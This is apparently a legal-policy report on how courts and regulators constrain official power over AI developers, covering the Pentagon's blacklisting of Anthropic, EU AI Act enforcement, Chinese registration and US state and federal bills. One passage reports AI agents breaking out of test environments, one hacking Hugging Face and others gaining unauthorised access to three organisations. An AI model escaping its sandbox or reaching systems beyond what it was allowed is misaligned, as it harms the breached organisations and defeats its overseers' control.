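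*Ralls* is probably the best precedent for a developer like Anthropic. It involved national security, a statute that limited review and an official who had withheld the evidence. Much of Amazon's report on the Fable bypass was presumably unclassified, since it came from a private company's researchers. The government could argue that its calls with Anthropic were a sufficient hearing and that the company saw a demonstration of the flaw. But Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, and a court would probably want the company to see the underlying report.

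Winning on this ground has limited value. The court in *Ralls* required the government only to show the company its unclassified evidence and hear a reply. The company did not get its wind farms back, and the President could then have made the same decision again.

Companies hit by chip restrictions can also use due process to contest penalties for conduct that came before a change in policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had changed its policy after the broadcasts. A cloud company facing a fine for rentals in 2024 could raise the same defence against BIS's new reading of its October 2023 chip rule. A Malaysian data centre that is refused chips would usually have no constitutional claim of its own, because foreign companies without property or a presence in the United States generally lack these rights.

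### Equal treatment

A developer could also complain that officials restricted it but spared a rival. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one". Such a claim requires proof that officials intentionally treated the plaintiff differently from similar people without a rational basis.

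Mark and Scher think that such a claim against an AI licensing decision would very probably fail. Officials could point to almost any difference between two models to justify treating them differently, and the Court has since said that the theory fits poorly where a decision depends on individual judgement. Courts would therefore give very little protection to equal treatment, one of the eight rule-of-law requirements.

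### Why few cases reach a judgment

Secrecy makes all these claims harder to prove. A judge may read classified evidence in private, but the developer's engineers usually cannot, so they cannot question what officials say about their model. In the TikTok case, the government gave the justices evidence that the company could not see. The Court declined to consider that evidence, a decision Justice Gorsuch welcomed, but still gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do.

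Court cases also last much longer than a frontier model stays competitive. Commerce listed the Xinjiang mill in July 2020, and the appeals court ruled on the mill's request for temporary relief two years later. In the tariff litigation, lower courts ruled against the government in 2025 but put their rulings on hold, so the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case. The toy company that gave the decision its name had won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court ordered its suit dismissed because it had been filed in the wrong court (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

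A developer can ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the restriction during the case. It must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. Lost revenue alone often doesn't count as irreparable. A judge will also be reluctant to grant an injunction after only a few days of reading if told that it might help foreign spies.

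The government can sometimes end a case by lifting the restriction, as happened a week after Legion sued over the June order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), however, the government took a man off its No Fly List and argued that his suit was moot, and the Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it would refrain from putting him back on the list for the same reasons. Legion might have relied on this precedent, since officials never renounced the power they had used, but it dropped its claims.

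Standing requirements limit who else can sue. After the June order, the policy writer Dean Ball asked who "outside the labs" could bring a First Amendment case, in a post that Zvi reproduced in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Paying customers are the best candidates, because they lose a service they have bought and can claim a right to receive speech. A researcher who only hoped to use the model someday would probably lack standing.

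The developer has the clearest injury but often the strongest reasons not to sue, because it may need an export licence, a government contract or early approval of its next model from the same officials. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* reports that Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting and won one of two early rulings. Anthropic negotiated over the export order instead. The blacklisting threatened its business indefinitely, whereas talks over the export order offered a way to get Fable back within weeks.

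## What did the courts decide about the blacklisting of Anthropic?

In March 2026, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a different court. A federal judge in California struck down one exclusion in August, and a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Both courts issued full decisions on how far officials may go against a developer that refuses their terms, whereas Commerce withdrew the June export order before any judge ruled on it.

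### How the contract talks failed

The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The department cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed officials to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

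In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

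The department also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, who negotiated for it, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call during an operation.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

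At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

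Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two exclusion laws

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it worried that foreign spies or other hostile groups might tamper with technology the military buys. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives federal agencies in general a similar exclusion power, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

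| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies exclusion | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product and so disrupt or alter how it works |
| Hostile intent | Required, according to the California court | Not required, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
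| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Normally notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if the need is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It could not combine the cases because a supplier excluded under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

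The early rulings conflicted. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. She did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching suppliers.

On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. In its *Order* (2026), the court acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. The department could therefore keep Claude out of its own work while both cases continued, but it could not enforce the wider boycott.

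### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin issued her final decision on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

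Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if Amodei had said nothing publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. If that was the real concern, accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the blacklisting.

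Courts let the government respond to speech more freely when it acts as an employer or a buyer. Lin held that these measures went beyond a buyer's role, since they also restricted dealings between private companies, and that the government would lose even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

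Lin also found that officials had violated due process. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so officials had to give it notice and a chance to respond first unless they could show real urgency, which they had not done.

An earlier hearing might well have changed the result. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before use. The government did not dispute this. It dropped its argument about a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

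Finally, Lin ruled that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary:

- Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.
- Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one.
- Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.
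- Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

The missing intelligence assessment matters most for the wider question of discretion. The regulations assigned it to an official outside the negotiations, who would have given the evidence some separate scrutiny, though still from inside the department. Instead, the person who had failed to get the contract he wanted from Anthropic also judged whether the company was dangerous.

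The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin set aside that order and the designation, and permanently barred their enforcement. Lin also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the president's instruction. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims involving agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

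### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant things like sabotage and malicious code. Katsas answered that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he called such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he did not think the statute required bad intent.

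The majority deferred heavily to Hegseth. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether his determination was reasonable. They also resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. The general rule since *Loper Bright* is considerably less favourable to the government.

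According to Steptoe, the majority accepted evidence of two incidents. In one, researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude and it would not answer them. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear a refusal during combat. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

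Lin had considered what seem to be the same two incidents and found little of substance in them. In the first, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record showed no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection.

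Lin's account makes both incidents look minor but doesn't fully answer Katsas. A model that nobody can alter after delivery can still refuse an order because of how its developer trained it. Testing should catch many such refusals but might miss one that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation. The department therefore had a legitimate concern about reliability, even though Michael's claim about a remote shutdown was unfounded.

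The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had taken adverse action against the company, but found no causal link between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority also thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to contest it.

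Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under § 4713 as well. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The law's wording gives her some support because it lists sabotage and maliciously introduced functions before other kinds of manipulation, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it.

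### Can both rulings be right?

The two rulings can both be right about what the statutes mean. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which suggests hostility, while § 4713 refers to "any person". The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive. Earlier in September, the government had also separated the two determinations, telling the appeals court that they were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

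The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First Amendment applies equally to both statutes. Lin was judging a broader set of measures, including the boycott, and those are hard to explain as a response to a contract dispute. The department's need for a dependable supplier does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. But the two courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that the § 3252 designation itself was retaliatory, and Hegseth issued it on the same day as the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

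They also disagree about how urgent the matter was. On 18 August, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit itself had held that officials should normally give notice before they label a business a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision. In the Anthropic case, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the government's own plan for Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

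The majority's reading of "manipulate" seems to cover other developers too, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The definition would then do little to separate a dangerous supplier from a safe one. An official would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary, but if courts accept any reasonable finding, officials have broad discretion over which developer to exclude. The department could answer that a developer that accepts all lawful uses poses less risk than one that reserves the right to object. That distinction is sensible, but the statute does not state it, so a developer could not have learned it by reading the law.

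### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

Both sides agree that the department can refuse to buy Claude. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A military that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations to carry out.

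Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied at the May hearing that an official who distrusts a supplier can simply stop doing business with it. But the department also buys from contractors that may build Claude into their own products, so cancelling its direct contract would not have removed Claude completely. This is a good reason for an exclusion that covers subcontractors. Lin objected that Michael's memo never mentioned this reason, and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

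A boycott would cost Anthropic far more than a lost sale. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because customers with military contracts would have to choose between Claude and the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the measures.

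That estimate comes from Anthropic, and its business has grown quickly since. Harris and Cho report that its annual revenue rate passed $47 billion in May. Lin gave this growth little weight because she had already suspended the wider measures in March. But the § 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout, so the figures suggest that Anthropic could survive a ban limited to defence work.

### What the government can still do

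The department can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. It cannot enforce the § 3252 designation or the wider boycott while Lin's judgment stands. Civilian agencies may still choose another supplier through ordinary purchasing, but they cannot rely on the president's ban.

The exact reach of the surviving exclusion is uncertain. Steptoe says the department must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database to apply the exclusion broadly, and it had not done so by 19 October. The department has also suggested that contractors may not run Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to its contracts. Steptoe thinks this may go beyond what the act allows.

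On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic would normally wait for a ruling on that request before petitioning the Supreme Court.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. If it does, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide whether Hegseth was punishing a critic or dropping a supplier, and it could disagree with the D.C. Circuit.

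## How do the EU, China and US states limit their regulators?

US officials restricted Anthropic under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union, China and a few US states have rules written specifically for AI models. Such rules can specify in advance which official may act, on what grounds and after what procedure. The EU's rules do this most fully, but most of their protections for developers are still untested.

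### How a model falls under the EU's strictest rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, defines this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

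Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform.

A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each combination of a parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and a token (a word or part of a word in the training data). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to:

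6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This model is under the threshold, but doubling its training data would take it over, to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, used a threshold ten times higher for most models.

*Article 52* in the European Commission's official text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it bears the burden of proof. If its arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the strict duties apply.

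The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Such a decision is much harder to predict, because an annex to the Act lists criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users without assigning them weights, and the Commission can amend the list.

A provider whose model the European Commission has designated as having systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. To challenge the original decision, it has to go to court. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a provider can see whether its rivals' models are on it.

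### What the Commission can do to a provider

The European Commission has enforced the rules on models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can begin by asking a provider for documents. *Article 91* in the Commission's text requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and the deadline.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Under *Article 92* of the European Commission's text, it must give reasons when it asks for access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets its evaluators demand the model's weights and source code, and make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing.

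The strongest power is in Article 93 of the European Commission's text, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request safety measures, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher step. A judge might still require one, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

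The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined. *Article 101* of the European Commission's text caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so one with €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

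### Hearings, reasons and courts

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted versions, provided they do not share them with the provider. The Commission's internal documents remain confidential. These rules were designed mainly to protect commercial secrets, but similar ones could have let independent engineers examine the evidence against Fable 5 without making it public.

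Providers also have rights before the Commission restricts a model. *Article 94*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives them the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product inspections. Under it, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

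Providers can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU's courts, according to a recital on the Future of Life Institute's website. Judges' powers are broadest over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. They tend to defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments, so a provider that disputes how dangerous its model is may struggle to win.

EU courts have overturned Commission decisions against large technology companies, but this can take years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. Challenging a decision in court does not automatically suspend it, so a developer whose model had been withdrawn would need a judge to suspend the decision while the case continued.

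### An emergency power with weaker limits

The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 also let it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must find both a prima facie infringement (one that appears likely on a first look at the evidence) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

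This standard is stricter than the "unacceptable risk" behind the US export order, because a provider that appears to have complied with the Act should be safe. However, the rules for AI models set no time limit on interim measures, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires them to last for a specified period. The duty to hear the provider afterwards comes only from the regulation on product inspections.

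The Commission's authority to impose interim bans is also open to challenge. The AI Act requires it to write rules for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but doesn't expressly mention interim bans. In the Digital Services Act, legislators granted the equivalent power themselves. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that only legislators could grant. The Commission could reply that it was only setting out how to use its existing power to have models withdrawn. No court has ruled on the question.

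The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states, which have a power similar to the US "is informed" letter. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports (civilian goods with military uses), a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because of a suspected military or weapons use. The AI Act's procedural rights would not apply to that decision. Europe therefore places stricter limits on its market regulators than on its security officials, as the United States does.

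### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned models' security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

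According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, the AI Office called its letter a "simple request for information". The term was confusing because other parts of the Act let a company decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and other requests, and the Commission can fine a model provider that fails to comply.

Officials then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient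 and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

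In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. No restriction, withdrawal or fine against a model provider is publicly known, so no court has had to rule on one.

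Both companies would have serious defences. The Act exempts research activities, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources counter that the escapes may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could also object to fines for what happened earlier in the summer. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

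The Commission has wide discretion over whom to investigate. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has told companies that sign its voluntary code of practice to expect more trust and fewer information requests. Favouritism is less likely because the policy is public and any provider can sign, but the policy also pressures companies to join a code that is supposed to be voluntary. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office is responsible for codes and guidelines as well as enforcement, so the same officials help write the guidance and judge compliance.

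Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising models by 2030. An understaffed regulator must leave some cases alone, and political pressure can influence which ones. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

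### Registration in China

China comes closest to requiring a licence for AI models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A company that uses a model only internally does not need to register it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

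A 2024 technical standard told companies to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. But many of those questions are political. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity or harms China's image. Only an official can say whether an answer about a political leader counts as acceptable.

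The CAC publishes lists of registered services, which totalled 302 by the end of 2024, but it does not publish refusals. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months. This is only one company's experience, but it shows that applicants can be unsure why they failed even when the standard is detailed.

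The legal form of registration makes it harder to appeal a refusal. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires officials who refuse a licence to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. It also forbids ministries to create licences by their own rules. The Interim Measures are ministry-level rules, and they call registration a filing, although a company that needs one cannot safely launch without it. A refused company could argue that it had in effect been denied a licence, but the CAC could reply that it had only declined to accept a filing.

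In China, a company can challenge an official decision by asking for administrative reconsideration, normally within 60 days, or by suing within six months. Officials must prove that the decision was lawful, and judges can annul it for lack of evidence or abuse of power. However, courts cannot review acts of state in defence or foreign affairs, and the Communist Party has authority over the courts. If the Cyberspace Administration of China itself made the decision, it also handles the reconsideration.

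In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains that companies under investigation by China's competition agencies rarely challenged them in court, partly because the agencies had so much discretion over the outcome. An AI company that needs approval for its next model has a similar reason not to sue its regulator. No court case over a refused registration is publicly known.

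Chinese officials' use of discretion over foreign chips has been even less visible. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Reuters, officials later told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete.

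Chinese officials have plausible security and industrial reasons to reduce dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. But they gave these instructions as private guidance, with no published rule or formal decision. A company that wanted to challenge them might have had trouble showing a court that an order existed.

### Disclosure laws in US states

California gives its officials much less power over models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

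California's SB 53 does not let any official block a model. The attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the state has to prove its case to a judge. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

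New York's legislature put a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law does not appear to let officials refuse registration because they think a model is dangerous, a power that could turn registration into a form of control. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

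Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to this approach, which would provide independent evidence of how a developer manages risk. It also seems to rely on disclosure and penalties rather than requiring permission to release a model.

These laws limit discretion mainly by giving officials little to decide. A developer writes its own safety plan, and the state checks whether the developer followed it. The drawback is that a developer with a weak plan can comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this. No court is known to have imposed a penalty under any of the three laws. Congress could still override them.

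### What a right to compute protects

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This wording closely follows the strict scrutiny test from free speech cases, and the act extends that protection to chips and data centres.

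If a Montana county banned all data centres because residents complained about noise, an owner could argue that a noise limit would solve the problem with a much smaller restriction, and the county would probably lose. The county would have a good defence if it adopted the noise limit instead, because the act recognises preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. A Montana governor who wanted to pause every large project, as Greg Abbott did in Texas, would have to explain why a narrower pause would not work.

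The act binds only the state and its local governments, so it would not have helped against the June export order or a federal chip rule. Montana's legislators can also repeal it or pass a law that makes an exception. And it sets no deadlines for officials' decisions, so a developer might still wait months for a decision on a permit.

Supporters value the act because it makes the government justify its restrictions. Critics can answer that legislators set a very strict standard for restricting any computing before anyone knew which uses would prove dangerous. A state that wanted to require safety tests for a powerful model might have to show that each test was strictly necessary, which is hard to do before any harm has occurred. No court is known to have applied the act. Judges could make restrictions easier to justify by accepting officials' predictions of danger, as the Supreme Court did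 in the TikTok case.

### The systems compared

The table compares the EU's powers over models with Chinese registration and the disclosure laws of California and New York. It omits Montana's act because that act limits officials' powers without creating any over models.

| Requirement | European Union | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Clear for evaluations and fines, disputable for interim bans | Ministry-level rules that work like a licensing law | Clear |
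| Published standard | Precise compute threshold, vague test for withdrawal | Detailed tests, broad political duties | Precise thresholds for compute and revenue |
| Notice and hearing | Yes, but it can follow an urgent measure | Uncertain for a refused registration | Court case before a contested penalty |
| Written reasons | Required | Unclear in at least one reported refusal | State must set out its case in court |
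| Independently checked evidence | Optional, by experts the Commission chooses | No independent check required | A judge weighs the evidence |
| Equal treatment | Public list of models, but closer scrutiny of companies outside the code | Approvals are public, refusals are not | Same duties for all large developers |
| Proportion and time limit | Fines must be proportionate, but bans need no end date | No clear limit on an unregistered service's exclusion | Capped penalties and no power to ban |
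| Court review | Strong for fines, probably more deferential on technical risk | Available in law, weak in practice | Ordinary courts |
| Use so far | Information requests only | Hundreds of registrations, no known court challenge | No known penalty; New York's law is not yet in force |

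## What powers and limits do the bills in Congress contain?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, no federal statute defined when officials could stop a dangerous AI model. House members introduced two bills on 23 July that would define this. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before it has caused any harm. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

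### Which companies the bills cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill may therefore exclude a developer that only lets people download its weights, but cover a software company that builds its product on someone else's model, even if that company cannot shut down the model itself.

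The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts operations instead of dollars and adds duties as companies get bigger.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; hire an auditor every year |
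| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

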